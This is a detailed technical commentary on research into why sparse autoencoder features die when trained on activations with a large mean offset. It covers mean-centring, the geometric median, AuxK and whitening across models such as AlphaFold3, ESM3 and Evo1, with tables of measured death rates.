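Unlike the gradient on the encoder bias, the gradient on the encoder row has an extra factor of x − b, which has roughly the length of μ at the start. Simon and colleagues varied ‖μ‖ from 10 to 200 with γ fixed at 20 and found that the ratio between these two gradients grew in proportion to ‖μ‖, as follows from the equations. However, the parameter that has to learn μ is the shared bias b, not the encoder bias. The direct gradient on b, through the term added back after decoding, is −2e, which also lacks the extra factor.

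Many optimisers rescale gradients, so Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment with SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient and so moves every parameter by the same amount. The features still captured μ within a few thousand steps, whatever its length. The bias learned about 60% of μ in 1 million steps when ‖μ‖ was 10, and had barely moved when ‖μ‖ was 200. This shows that the bias can learn slowly even when the size of its gradients has no effect on its updates.

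The features also remove the error e that trains the bias b. At first, e contains most of μ on every token, so the gradient on b points consistently towards μ. After about 100,000 steps of ordinary training, the features reconstruct μ. The remaining error varies from token to token, so the gradient on b has little consistent direction.

To measure this effect, Simon and colleagues froze all the feature weights at γ = 20 and trained only the bias, which learned about 99% of μ within 120,000 steps. When the features trained alongside it, the bias had learned only 87% after 1 million steps. Since γ and the data were the same, competition from the features must have caused most of the delay in this experiment.

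On real activations, the mean can be too far away for the bias b to reach during training. Simon and colleagues follow the TopK design of Gao and colleagues, who train with Adam. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate per step when its gradients keep the same sign. At 0.001, the highest learning rate that Simon and colleagues tried on real activations, each entry of b could move by about 100 in 100,000 steps. AlphaFold3's mean vector has a length of about 80,000, so in that time the bias could learn about 0.1% of it if it lay in one dimension, or 0.25% if it were spread evenly over four.

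This estimate assumes training with Adam, which the paper does not state outright, but it fits the paper's measurements. After 100,000 steps, the bias had reached less than 0.3% of μ in AlphaFold3, in layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and in layer 30 of ESM3. At 0.001 per step, the bias would need 80 million steps to move 80,000 in one dimension, even without competition from the features.

One possible remedy is to raise the learning rate for the bias alone. Gao and colleagues note that, in theory, this rate should grow in proportion to the size of the data, but they found that a very wide range of values worked about equally well. However, they scale their inputs to length one and start the bias near the centre of the data, so it doesn't have far to move. Simon and colleagues do not report trying a separate rate on data with a large offset.

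### The same γ with a different recovery time

Multiplying all activations by ten leaves γ and the born-dead features unchanged, but the bias must then move ten times as far. Two layers with the same γ can therefore start with the same share of dead features but recover at very different speeds.

Simon and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3. The two have nearly the same γ, and about 98% of features start dead on both, but AlphaFold3's mean vector is about 160 times as long. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

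These are layers of two different models, so other differences between them may matter too. The SignSGD experiment is better evidence because it varies ‖μ‖ while holding γ fixed. Simon and colleagues raised γ in the synthetic data by enlarging the offset, which also raised ‖μ‖, so the slower recovery they found at high γ may be due mainly to ‖μ‖.

The difference in scale may also explain why dead features recover less on real activations than on synthetic data. In layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, about 75% of features were still dead at the end of normal training. On synthetic data with the same γ, the dead-by-TopK share fell by 61 percentage points in a single burst.

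The 98% figure for AlphaFold3 conflicts with the 72% that Simon and colleagues give in their introduction, also for a trained SAE. They don't explain the difference. The lower figure may come from training with AuxK, since the introduction mentions auxiliary losses, or from a longer run.

### Collateral death

The collapse that frees places in the top k also kills features. As the activations of the features that held those places fall, some overshoot and end up below zero on every token. Simon and colleagues use the term "collateral death" for this change from a firing feature to a dead-by-ReLU one.

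The bias can make this worse. Moving b towards μ raises the pre-activations of features whose encoder directions point away from μ, but lowers those of features whose directions point towards it. In normal training at γ = 20, pre-activations that had just dropped below zero kept falling as the bias was updated, but they stopped near zero when the bias was frozen.

Simon and colleagues measured how the two dead groups changed during the collapse. The dead-by-TopK column here excludes features that are dead-by-ReLU:

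| γ | Change in dead-by-TopK, percentage points | Change in dead-by-ReLU, percentage points | Ratio of new ReLU deaths to TopK revivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about −25 | almost none | 0.04 |
| 8 | −61 | about −2 | −0.03 |
| 14 | −52 | +15 | 0.29 |
| 30 | −32 | +31 | about 1 |

The −2 comes from multiplying the ratio by the change in dead-by-TopK. At γ = 20, the ratio was 0.50, so new deaths cancelled half of the revival. At γ = 30, they cancelled nearly all of it, so the total number of dead features barely changed even though about a third of the dictionary's features switched from one kind of death to the other.

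A larger offset causes more collateral death because the winners' activations must grow in proportion to ‖μ‖ to reconstruct it. Those activations then have further to fall, so more of the winners overshoot and die. Very high learning rates made the collapse steeper and killed more features, while very low rates made it more gradual.

Dead-by-ReLU features also replace dead-by-TopK features on real activations. In layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, dead-by-TopK features fell by 79 percentage points during the collapse and dead-by-ReLU features rose by 76. AlphaFold3 and layer 30 of ESM3 showed the same pattern and then levelled off. Someone tracking only the total number of dead features would probably miss this change.

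### What AuxK repairs

AuxK gives dead features a gradient through its auxiliary loss, but in the version that Simon and colleagues use, the auxiliary reconstruction also passes through ReLU. A feature whose pre-activation is negative on every token contributes nothing to that reconstruction and gets no gradient. This version of AuxK can therefore train features that lost the TopK competition, but not features that are dead-by-ReLU.

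At γ = 20, dead-by-TopK features revived at about the same speed with and without AuxK, but AuxK eliminated the early rise in dead-by-ReLU features. It kept other features from falling below zero during the collapse but did not revive those that were born below zero.

Simon and colleagues also checked whether AuxK speeds up learning of the bias. At five values of γ between 8 and 50, the bias changed in nearly the same way over training with and without AuxK. This rules out faster bias learning, the most natural explanation for the smaller number of dead-by-ReLU features.

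With AuxK, the ratio of new ReLU deaths to TopK revivals stayed near zero up to γ = 20, then rose sharply to about 1 at γ = 30. Simon and colleagues say AuxK helps less at high γ because most dead-by-ReLU features there were born dead, which makes preventing new deaths less important, and because AuxK no longer prevents new deaths.

The second reason seems at least as important. At γ = 30, the formula gives 44% of features born dead-by-ReLU, and the collapse adds another 31 percentage points, so preventing those extra deaths would have saved nearly a third of the dictionary.

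On real activations, the benefit of AuxK varies a lot. In layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead at the end of training without AuxK, and with it the share levelled off at about 25%. On the worst models, at least 75% of features were still dead even with AuxK.

AuxK works much better when the bias starts near the centre of the data. Gao and colleagues start it there, and they found that AuxK left almost no dead features by the end of training, with about 10% more computation. In their SAE with 2 million features on GPT-2, the number of dead features rose early on, then generally fell if they used AuxK, started with parallel encoder and decoder directions, or did both. These results support using AuxK to treat features that stop firing during training, but they don't test it against a large mean offset, because the starting bias has already removed most of the offset.

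### A run at γ = 40 that recovered

One of the synthetic experiments does not fit this account easily. Simon and colleagues report that, at γ = 40, an SAE with AuxK ended up with almost no dead features after a collapse at around 800,000 steps. The SAE without AuxK did not recover within 2 million steps.

At γ = 40, the formula predicts that 46% of features are born dead-by-ReLU. AuxK gives these features no gradient, so only the bias can revive them. The bias would have to learn about 95% of μ to reduce their share to 2%. Simon and colleagues report elsewhere that the bias learns only 50–70% of μ when γ is 30 or more, with or without AuxK. They attribute the recovery to AuxK giving a gradient to features that would otherwise be stuck, but this doesn't explain how the dead-by-ReLU features recovered.

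The results were much worse in another of their experiments at γ = 40, which used 8,192 features and k = 64. More than 84% of features were dead at every learning rate except the highest, with or without AuxK. A high learning rate may therefore have helped the successful run, since it moves the bias further at each step. But if the SAE without AuxK in that comparison had the same rate, its bias should have learned about as fast, and it should have recovered many of its features too. Simon and colleagues chose the best learning rate separately for each method on real activations. If they did the same here, the two SAEs may have had different rates.

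Whether AuxK fails at a given γ also depends on the learning rate, the length of training and perhaps the size of the dictionary, so γ = 30 is not a firm limit.

### Ghost gradients

In tests by Simon and colleagues, ghost gradients similarly did not fix deaths caused by a mean offset, though they helped somewhat on some models with features that died in training. The tests used ReLU SAEs with four strengths of the L1 penalty and measured how many features were dead after 100,000 steps.

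Simon and colleagues suspect the reason is the size of the ghost gradient, which is proportional to the exponential of the pre-activation. On their synthetic data at γ = 20, a typical negative shift is about −9, which makes this factor about 0.0001. On AlphaFold3, a mean of length 80,000 in 384 dimensions gives a typical negative shift of about −4,000, and the exponential of −4,000 rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. These two calculations are not in the paper. If the explanation is right, a typical dead-by-ReLU feature on AlphaFold3 gets no ghost gradient.

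### Features that die during training

A feature can also start alive and die later for reasons unrelated to the mean offset. These deaths are easy to identify in an SAE that starts with no dead features.

A strong L1 penalty is the clearest case. For a feature with activation z_i, the loss ‖e‖² + λΣz has the gradient

∂L/∂z_i = −2(e · d_i) + λ

The first term raises the activation when that reduces the error, and the penalty λ always lowers it. If λ is larger than the benefit on most tokens, training keeps lowering the feature's pre-activation until it is negative on every token. The gradient then vanishes and the feature stays dead. Simon and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE on layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that had no dead features at initialisation. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the highest of the four they tried, about 80% of its features died. They say gradually lowering k can have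 the same effect in a TopK SAE.

A high learning rate can kill features because a single large update may push a feature below zero on every token. Simon and colleagues give contradictory evidence for this. In their text, they report that raising the learning rate in a synthetic experiment increased the share of dead features from near zero to over 90%, whether or not the data was centred. But in the caption of the plot for that experiment, they report that the share stayed below 6% at every learning rate when the data was centred. Gao and colleagues offer informal support, having noticed that the number of dead features tended to fall when they lowered the learning rate partway through training.

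Adam can also kill a feature that rarely fires. It divides a running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. While a feature is inactive, both averages decay towards zero. Simon and colleagues cite Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) as finding that a brief activation can then cause a disproportionately large update, which makes the feature inactive again.

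With the Adam settings that Gao and colleagues use, the first average keeps 90% of its old value at each step and the second keeps 99.9%. After a feature has been inactive for a long time, a gradient g makes the first average 0.1g and the second 0.001g². The update is then 0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.2 times the learning rate, however small g is. Adam keeps moving the weight while the first average decays, so even if the feature never fires again, the weight moves by about 32 times the learning rate in total. SparseAdam, a variant of Adam, avoids this by not updating the averages of inactive features.

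### An early replication with almost-dead features

Features died this way in early attempts to reproduce *Towards Monosemanticity*. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda describes training SAEs on a one-layer language model with 2,048 neurons. In his first few attempts, almost all features were dead because the L1 penalty was too high.

A later SAE with 16,384 features had no completely dead ones, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nanda gave new random weights to features that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, which may be why none were completely dead.

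Nearly all of the rare features had almost the same encoder direction. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the average of the rare features' encoder rows was above 0.95. Nanda found that this shared direction was unrelated to the activation mean μ. The result is therefore not an early observation of features born dead from a mean offset, whose encoder directions would point away from μ and otherwise be random.

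A second SAE with a different random seed learned almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two averages. Random starting weights could not produce this agreement, so training must have moved the features toward it. When Nanda prevented the SAE from using that direction, a new group of rare features formed around a different one.

A reader of the post suggested that these features were still dying. If a feature is not useful for reconstruction, the L1 penalty favours an encoder direction that puts almost every activation on the negative side. Many features could end up with the same direction, and each would get fewer updates as it fired less often. Nanda found this persuasive, but neither tested it by following the features through training.

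## Subtracting the mean before training

The shared bias can take too long to learn a large activation mean, so Simon and colleagues also tried starting the bias at the centre of the activations instead of at zero. If the centre is the mean μ, the pre-activation of feature i starts as

w_i · (x − μ) + b_enc,i

With the encoder bias at zero, subtracting the mean leaves only the signal in each feature's pre-activation, so no feature can have a negative pre-activation on every token. The SAE also adds the mean back after decoding, so the features no longer have to reconstruct it. This removes the cause of the early growth and collapse of activations that leads to collateral death.

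At the start of training, this has the same effect as subtracting μ from the whole dataset. It adds no computation when the SAE runs, because the SAE subtracts its shared bias anyway.

### A test of the cause on real activations

In the survey of 454 layers, other properties such as effective rank could have contributed to the link between γ and feature death. Mean-centring changes only the offset, because subtracting the same vector from every token leaves the variance of each dimension, the correlations between dimensions and the heaviness of the tails unchanged. If one of those properties alone caused feature death, centring would not prevent it.

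Simon and colleagues counted dead features in untrained SAEs with and without centring:

| Model and layer | Dead before centring | Dead after centring |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3, Pairformer | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| ESM2-650M, layer 1 | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-B, layer 1 | 86.4% | 1.0% |
| ModernBERT, layer 5 | 67.5% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, layer 4 | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 32.7% | 0.0% |

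The paper's main text describes the change on AlphaFold3 as a fall from 98% to under 5% dead features. The figures here are for the layer in each model with the most dead features after centring, so the model's other layers have no more than this. In 14 of the 19 models, at most 2.3% of the features in this layer are dead. In the other five, including Evo1, more than 20% remain dead because most of the layer's variance lies in few directions.

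Subtracting the mean changes only the offset of the activations, and in most models it prevents nearly all feature deaths. This is the best evidence that the offset causes feature death on real activations.

The size of the improvement on ESM3 is less certain. Simon and colleagues say in their introduction that centring reduces dead features at initialisation from 83% to near zero, but they don't name the layer. In an appendix, they give 83% as the share still dead on layer 9 after training, down from about 98% at the start. In another of their experiments, a trained ESM3 SAE has about 1,400 live features out of 8,192, so about 83% are dead there too. The 83% in the introduction may therefore be a rate after training.

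### Death rates after training

On layer 24 of ESM3, training an uncentred SAE left about 75% of features dead without AuxK and about 25% with it. In a centred SAE, the share of dead features started near zero and stayed there.

Simon and colleagues also compared the methods on one middle layer of each model after 1 million training steps. Centring made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low, but greatly reduced the number of dead features on ESM3 and AlphaFold3. Evo1 was the only model in which a substantial share of features stayed dead for geometric reasons.

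On synthetic data with γ = 40, centring kept the share of dead features near zero throughout training and reduced the reconstruction error about tenfold. AuxK reached a similar number of live features only much later.

### When the arithmetic mean is the wrong centre

The arithmetic mean is a poor centre when a few tokens have extreme values. Suppose 1% of tokens have the value 10,000 in one dimension and the rest have 0. The mean in that dimension is 100, so subtracting it moves the extreme tokens to 9,900 and introduces an offset of −100 in the other 99%.

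The damage depends on how much the ordinary tokens vary. If their total spread in the other dimensions is 10, they have a γ of 10 after centring. In an SAE with 8,192 features and k = 64, the features with the most negative weights on the extreme dimension then fire on nearly every ordinary token, and those with the most positive weights fire on the extreme tokens. By the TopK formula, about 97% of features never fire, although almost none would have been dead without centring.

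These features are dead-by-TopK rather than dead-by-ReLU. A feature with a positive weight on the extreme dimension has a negative pre-activation on most ordinary tokens but a strongly positive one on the extreme tokens. Subtracting the exact mean can keep a feature from ever reaching the top k, but it can't make the pre-activation negative on every token.

Simon and colleagues avoid this problem by using the geometric median, which is the point m with the smallest total distance to all tokens:

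m minimises the sum of ‖x − m‖ over tokens

The arithmetic mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a token's influence on it grows with distance. Every token has the same influence on the geometric median, regardless of distance. In the example, the 1% of extreme tokens move the median by only about 0.1, compared with 100 for the mean. Extreme tokens can't move the median arbitrarily far as long as they make up less than half of all tokens.

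The two centres were nearly the same on 15 of the 19 models. On the other four, extreme tokens made the mean vector 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. Simon and colleagues compared death rates at initialisation on the layer of each model where the choice mattered most:

| Model and layer | No centring | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
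| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

Subtracting the arithmetic mean increased the number of dead features on three of the four models, so someone who tried only this version could wrongly conclude that the offset was harmless.

The direction of the mean may explain why DINOv3-7B improved. On three of the four models, the mean also pointed in a very different direction from the geometric median, with a cosine between 0.29 and 0.72. Subtracting a centre that points in the right direction but is 1.7 times the correct length leaves ordinary tokens with 0.7 times their original offset. If the centre's cosine with the right direction is only 0.72, the remaining offset is 1.2 times the original. With a length ratio of 5.5 and a cosine of 0.29, the other ends of the two ranges, it is about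 5.3 times the original. These combinations are only illustrations, because Simon and colleagues do not say which length belongs to which model.

They attribute the extreme tokens to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of a model's attention, and to register tokens, which are extra tokens in some vision models. The effect on the mean depends on how large and how common the extreme values are. One massive activation in a sequence of thousands of tokens may barely move the mean, which could be why GPT-2 is not among the affected models.

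Trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values, and the median of each dimension worked about equally well on the four models. Simon and colleagues prefer the geometric median because it doesn't require choosing how much to trim and is "affine-equivariant", meaning that it moves with the data under any linear change of coordinates. The second reason is slightly wrong, because the geometric median moves with the data when the data is shifted, rotated or uniformly rescaled, but not when some dimensions are stretched more than others.

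The geometric median is also cheap to compute. Simon and colleagues estimate it from 500 tokens with Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average that gives distant tokens less weight. With 500 independent tokens, the typical error of such an estimate is roughly ‖σ‖/√500, or about 4% of the spread. The remaining offset would correspond to a γ of about 0.04, which is far too small to kill features. (This is a rough calculation that treats the median as if it were as precise as a mean.)

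### Normalising each token does not remove the offset

Many SAE recipes normalise activations before training, which can be confused with mean-centring, especially because LayerNorm also subtracts a mean. Mean-centring subtracts each dimension's average over all tokens, while LayerNorm subtracts the average of the d numbers within a single token.

The four tokens with an outlier dimension from the earlier example show the difference. Their average is (10, 0, 0), and the feature again has encoder direction (−0.6, 0.8, 0):

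| Original token | Dataset mean subtracted | Pre-activation | LayerNorm, scaled to length one | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 0.2 | (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) | −0.82 |
| (9, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1) | 1.4 | (0.80, −0.27, −0.53) | −0.69 |
| (11, −1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) | −1.4 | (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) | −0.82 |
| (9, −1, 1) | (−1, −1, 1) | −0.2 | (0.80, −0.53, −0.27) | −0.91 |

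After mean-centring, the feature fires on two of the four tokens. After LayerNorm, the first dimension is still about 0.8 on every token, and the feature is still dead.

Simon and colleagues tested LayerNorm with each token rescaled to length √d. On ESM3, about 20% of features were dead after training, slightly fewer than with AuxK. But the LayerNorm SAE captured fewer known biological concepts than the ordinary SAE, in which about 75% of features were dead, so having more live features does not guarantee a more useful SAE.

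LayerNorm may help on ESM3 because it shortens the distance that the bias has to move. It gives every token length √d, so the mean can be no longer than √d. On AlphaFold3, that limit would be about 20, compared with an original length of about 80,000. This can't be the full explanation, because LayerNorm also shortens the mean in the synthetic data at γ = 40, where it neither fixed the dead features nor improved recovery of the true directions.

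Normalising tokens can be combined with subtracting a dataset centre. Gao and colleagues subtract each token's own average, scale the token to length one, and then start the shared bias at the geometric median. They think one of the main effects of normalising is to give the first positions in a sequence less importance. Massive activations often occur at those positions, so normalising first also limits how far extreme tokens shift the centre.

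### ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs

Mean-centring also helps SAEs without TopK, but these results are harder to compare because ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reach their sparsity through a penalty, whereas a TopK SAE activates at most k features per token. Simon and colleagues aimed for an average of 64 active features per token (an L0 of 64) but did not reach it on several models with a high γ.

A low death rate is uninformative when L0 is high. At initialisation, a centred ReLU SAE with 8,192 features has about 4,096 of them active on a typical token, so hardly any are dead. If training fails to make the SAE sparse, most features may stay alive only because they fire on a large share of inputs.

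With centring, the JumpReLU SAEs on AlphaFold3 and Evo1 both had 0.0% dead features, but their L0 was above 640, more than ten times the target. These two runs therefore provide no evidence that centring gives a usable JumpReLU SAE on such activations.

The results are more convincing on models with a moderate γ. In JumpReLU SAEs, centring reduced dead features from 62.8% to 0.0% on DINOv2-L, at a level of sparsity that Simon and colleagues consider reliable, and from 67.7% to 0% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Both original rates are above 50%, the formula's limit for features born dead-by-ReLU. Almost the same limit should apply to JumpReLU, because its threshold starts at only 0.001. Some features must therefore have died during training, and centring prevented those deaths too.

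In ReLU SAEs, subtracting the mean stopped the offset from causing dead features when the L1 penalty was weak, but a strong penalty still caused them.

### Whether the surviving features are better

An SAE with no dead features could still be useless if its features did not correspond to anything meaningful. Simon and colleagues used three measures of quality.

The 100 true directions in the synthetic data are known, so an SAE can be scored on how well it recovers them. Mean max cosine similarity is the cosine between each true direction and the closest SAE feature, averaged over all 100 directions. It is 1 if the SAE has recovered every direction. At γ = 40, it was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

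The score of 0.38 is close to chance. A dictionary of 100 random directions in 50 dimensions would score about 0.35, because some of them would lie fairly near each true direction. If this SAE had the default 100 features, it had learned almost nothing about the true directions. The measure does not penalise features that match no true direction, so a high score shows that the true directions are in the dictionary but not that every feature is meaningful.

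For ESM3, Simon and colleagues used 187 biological concepts from the Swiss-Prot protein database. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier on each SAE feature and counted the concept as captured if at least one feature had an F1 score above 0.7. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most instances of the concept and raises few false alarms. The SAEs on layer 24, with k = 16, captured the following numbers of concepts:

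| Features | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

On ESM3 with k = 16, a centred SAE with 2,048 features captured more concepts than an uncentred one with 8,192. But the uncentred SAE may have had fewer live features. In the monosemanticity experiment, which also used ESM3 and 8,192 features but had k = 64, only about 1,400 features were alive without centring. If the number was similar with k = 16, and nearly all of the centred SAE's features were alive, both SAEs captured about one concept for every 20 live features. The gain would then come from having more live features rather than better individual ones.

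The comparison also leaves out AuxK, which most people training a TopK SAE would use. Simon and colleagues selected the 187 concepts from 833 because they had already scored above 0.3 on ESM2, a related model, so 127 of 187 does not mean that the SAE captures two-thirds of known protein biology.

The third measure, the Monosemanticity Score of Pach and colleagues (2025), uses a separate model to measure the similarity among the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. Simon and colleagues used ESM2 to score ESM3 features and CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to score DINOv3 features. A feature that responds to one kind of input should score high, but a feature for something found in many otherwise different proteins or images could score low.

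On ESM3, centring doubled the number of features scoring above 0.5, but the number scoring above zero rose more, from about 1,500 to about 5,000. Among features scoring above zero, the share above 0.5 therefore fell by about 40%. Simon and colleagues conclude that the surviving features are more monosemantic, but these numbers support only the weaker claim that centring produces more monosemantic features in total. On DINOv3, almost no features had a meaningful score without centring, while most of the dictionary scored above zero with it.

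### Earlier versions of centring

The basic method dates from the start of the recent wave of SAE research in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues subtracted a shared bias before encoding and added it back after decoding. They found in toy models that the bias terms were important for performance. Their training activations had passed through a ReLU and so could not be negative. Every neuron that ever fires has a positive mean in such data, so there is always some mean offset.

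Sources differ on how they initialised the bias. Gao and colleagues credit them with using the geometric median, while Simon and colleagues say it was the activation mean. Gao and colleagues adopted the geometric median for their own SAEs in 2024 but, according to Simon and colleagues, did not test how much it contributed.

Anthropic's April 2024 update dropped the subtraction, so the encoder received x instead of x − b, and both biases started at zero. The update also scaled the dataset by a constant to give activation vectors an average length of √d, which does not change γ. Anthropic nevertheless reported that less than 1% of features were dead after training, counting a feature as dead if it did not fire on 10 million samples.

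Since the encoder no longer subtracts the shared bias, nothing can change a feature's pre-activation if it is negative on every training token, so features born dead-by-ReLU would have stayed dead. The low rate of dead features therefore suggests that few were born dead. For 10 million samples, the constant C in the ReLU formula is about 5.2, and the predicted share of born-dead features is below 1% only if γ is below about 2.2. If the formula holds for these activations, the SAEs had few dead features because the offset was modest, and the same recipe could fail badly on a model like AlphaFold3. Neither Anthropic nor Simon and colleagues make this calculation.

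In January 2025, Anthropic described a different initialisation method. It uses a sample of the data to set each feature's encoder bias so that the feature fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of features. With 100,000 features, for example, each feature initially fires on 10% of inputs. The encoder still does not subtract a shared bias.

This rule cancels the shift separately for each feature. If a feature has a shift of −10 and normally distributed signals with a standard deviation of 1, an encoder bias of about 8.7 makes its pre-activation positive on 10% of inputs (ignoring the small JumpReLU threshold). The rule depends on how often the feature fires rather than on an average, so a few extreme tokens have little influence on it. It also works for features with weak signals, which mean-centring alone does not help in the TopK competition. But the decoder bias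 starts at zero, so the SAE still has to learn to reconstruct μ.

Anthropic's team thought this initialisation was important for avoiding dead features. They also added a small penalty on features that do not fire and found it extremely helpful. They had not tested every choice separately, so the update does not show how much each contributed. The rule would need adjusting for the SAEs of Simon and colleagues, because 10,000 divided by 8,192 is more than 1.

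Another approach builds the starting directions from the data. In *Training SAEs*, a practical guide updated in November 2025, Stevens recommends choosing a random token for each feature, subtracting the dataset mean from it and blending the result with random weights. He cites Anthropic for a blend of 80% data and 20% random weights. Pierre Peigné tested an early form of the idea on toy data in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*. Starting from data samples immediately gave a mean max cosine similarity above 0.6, versus less than 0.3 with standard initialisation, but the advantage did not reliably last until the end of training.

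Subtracting the mean only while building the encoder weights leaves the SAE's inputs uncentred. In the four-token example, the second token minus the mean is (−1, 1, −1). A feature with this vector as its encoder weights has pre-activations of −11, −7, −11 and −11 on the original tokens, so it does not fire even on the token its weights came from.

Stevens advises readers not to worry about subtracting the mean from the data, because the SAE can learn the mean through the shared bias, which he initialises at zero. This is reasonable advice for activations with a small offset, but on AlphaFold3 the bias hardly moved towards the mean during training. Anyone using an existing recipe can check whether its encoder subtracts the shared bias, and that bias's initial value.

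Some recent work centres the activations before they reach the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M after normalising its activations with a mean and a scale from a separate sample. Pythia-70M is one of the 15 models on which Simon and colleagues found little difference between the arithmetic mean and the geometric median.

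## Deaths that remain when variance lies in few directions

Mean-centring removes the offset, but on layer 14 of the genomic model Evo1 it lowers the share of features dead at initialisation only from 96% to 73%. Simon and colleagues found that all the remaining dead features are dead-by-TopK. Nearly all of the layer's variance lies in 4 of 4,096 directions, so TopK selects from the same minority of features on every input.

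### Activations on a single line

Suppose that centred activations vary along one line only. Every activation vector is then a·u, where u is a fixed direction of length one and a is a number that is positive on some tokens and negative on others. With the encoder biases at zero, the pre-activation of feature i is

a (w_i · u)

Whatever the size of a, the k features with the largest w_i · u fire on every token with a positive a, and the k features with the most negative w_i · u fire on every token with a negative a. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, only 2k = 128 features ever fire, so 98.4% are dead. None of the dead features is dead-by-ReLU, because each has a positive pre-activation for one sign of a.

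With more directions, more features can win. Suppose the activations spread evenly over m directions, and consider the part of a feature's encoder direction that lies within them. The feature scores best on a token that points the same way as this part, and its score there is proportional to the part's length. To enter the top 64 of 8,192, the length must be at least 2.42 times the typical size of a single encoder weight. The squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, which gives these shares:

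| Directions with variance | Dead-by-TopK after centring |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 16 | 1% |

The table assumes unlimited tokens. With 100,000 tokens, the shares for 8 and 16 directions would be roughly five percentage points higher. Neither the one-line example nor the table comes from the paper. Features die in large numbers only when the variance lies in very few directions, regardless of the total number of dimensions.

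### Effective rank

Real activations have some variance in every direction, so counting directions requires a measure that gives little weight to the weak ones. Principal components are perpendicular directions, chosen so that the first has the most variance, the second has the most of what remains, and so on. If λ_j is the variance along component j and p_j is its share of the total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j)

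For example, suppose four components have variances of 70, 10, 10 and 10. Their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum −Σ p_j ln p_j is 0.94, and the effective rank is about 2.6. Four equal variances would give 4, and a single non-zero variance would give 1. Simon and colleagues compute the effective rank after rescaling every token, as they do for γ, and divide it by the number of dimensions d.

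### Evo1 and some early layers

Layer 14 of Evo1 has an effective rank of about 3, or 0.07% of its 4,096 dimensions, and its first four principal components hold 99% of the variance. The measured death rate is 73%, compared with the 79% calculated for four directions of equal variance. The other 1% of the variance may account for the difference, since it can determine how features rank on tokens where the four main components are weak.

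The formulas for features born dead assume that all features have about the same signal variance, which is far from true when variance lies in few directions. On Evo1, the median signal variance of live features is 2.9 times that of dead ones, but there is no sharp cut-off between the two groups. A feature with fairly large variance can still be dead if its score rises and falls with that of a stronger feature, because it is then outscored on every token. Features with small variance can survive by peaking on tokens where the strong ones have middling scores.

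Training helps only a little, and about 58% of Evo1's features are still dead at the end. This may be because centring also prevents the collapse in activations that revives dead-by-TopK features in uncentred SAEs, though Simon and colleagues do not test this explanation.

A milder version of the problem occurs in the first layers of four other models. The table shows the eight models whose worst layer, the one with the most dead features after centring, has an effective rank below 2% of its dimensions:

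| Model and layer | Effective rank, share of d | Dead at initialisation after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07% | 73.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12% | 23.5% |
| ESM2-3B, layer 1 | 1.22% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | 1.30% | 2.3% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.44% | 20.8% |
| ProGen2-base, layer 1 | 1.44% | 22.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, layer 4 | 1.80% | 0.0% |
| ProGen2-large, layer 1 | 1.85% | 0.5% |

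The middle layers of DINOv3-7B, ESM2-3B, ESM3 and ProGen2-base, where people more often train SAEs, do not have this problem. Simon and colleagues expect training to bring the early layers' dead-feature rates of 20–26% close to zero more easily than Evo1's 73%, but they give no results for SAEs trained on those layers.

Most of Evo1's features stay dead after centring, which subtracts the average activation. Simon and colleagues therefore overstate the result in their lay summary for ICML, where they write that centring "eliminates death across every model we tested". The paper makes the narrower claim that centring eliminates the deaths caused by outliers.

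### Whitening the activations

PCA whitening gives the activations a variance of 1 in every direction. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations so that each principal component becomes one coordinate, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every feature with an encoder row of length one then has the same signal variance. In the 19 worst layers, one from each model, Simon and colleagues found that whitening left 0.0% of features dead at initialisation.

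Whitening can't help in the example where all activations lie on one line, because they will still lie on a line after any rotation and rescaling. It works on Evo1 because the weak components have some variance to amplify.

Partial whitening is enough to prevent dead features on Evo1, at least before training. Simon and colleagues replaced each variance λ_j with λ_j^(1 − α), so that α = 0 is centring alone and α = 1 is full whitening. As α increased, the share of dead features fell steadily from 73%, reaching zero at an α of about 0.6. At that setting, a component that originally had 10,000 times the variance of another would still have about 40 times as much.

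Rescaling each original dimension to a variance of 1, without rotating the dimensions first, lowered the death rate on Evo1 only to 49%. This method leaves the correlations between dimensions unchanged. For example, if two dimensions each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.98, rescaling changes nothing, yet 99% of their joint variance lies along one diagonal.

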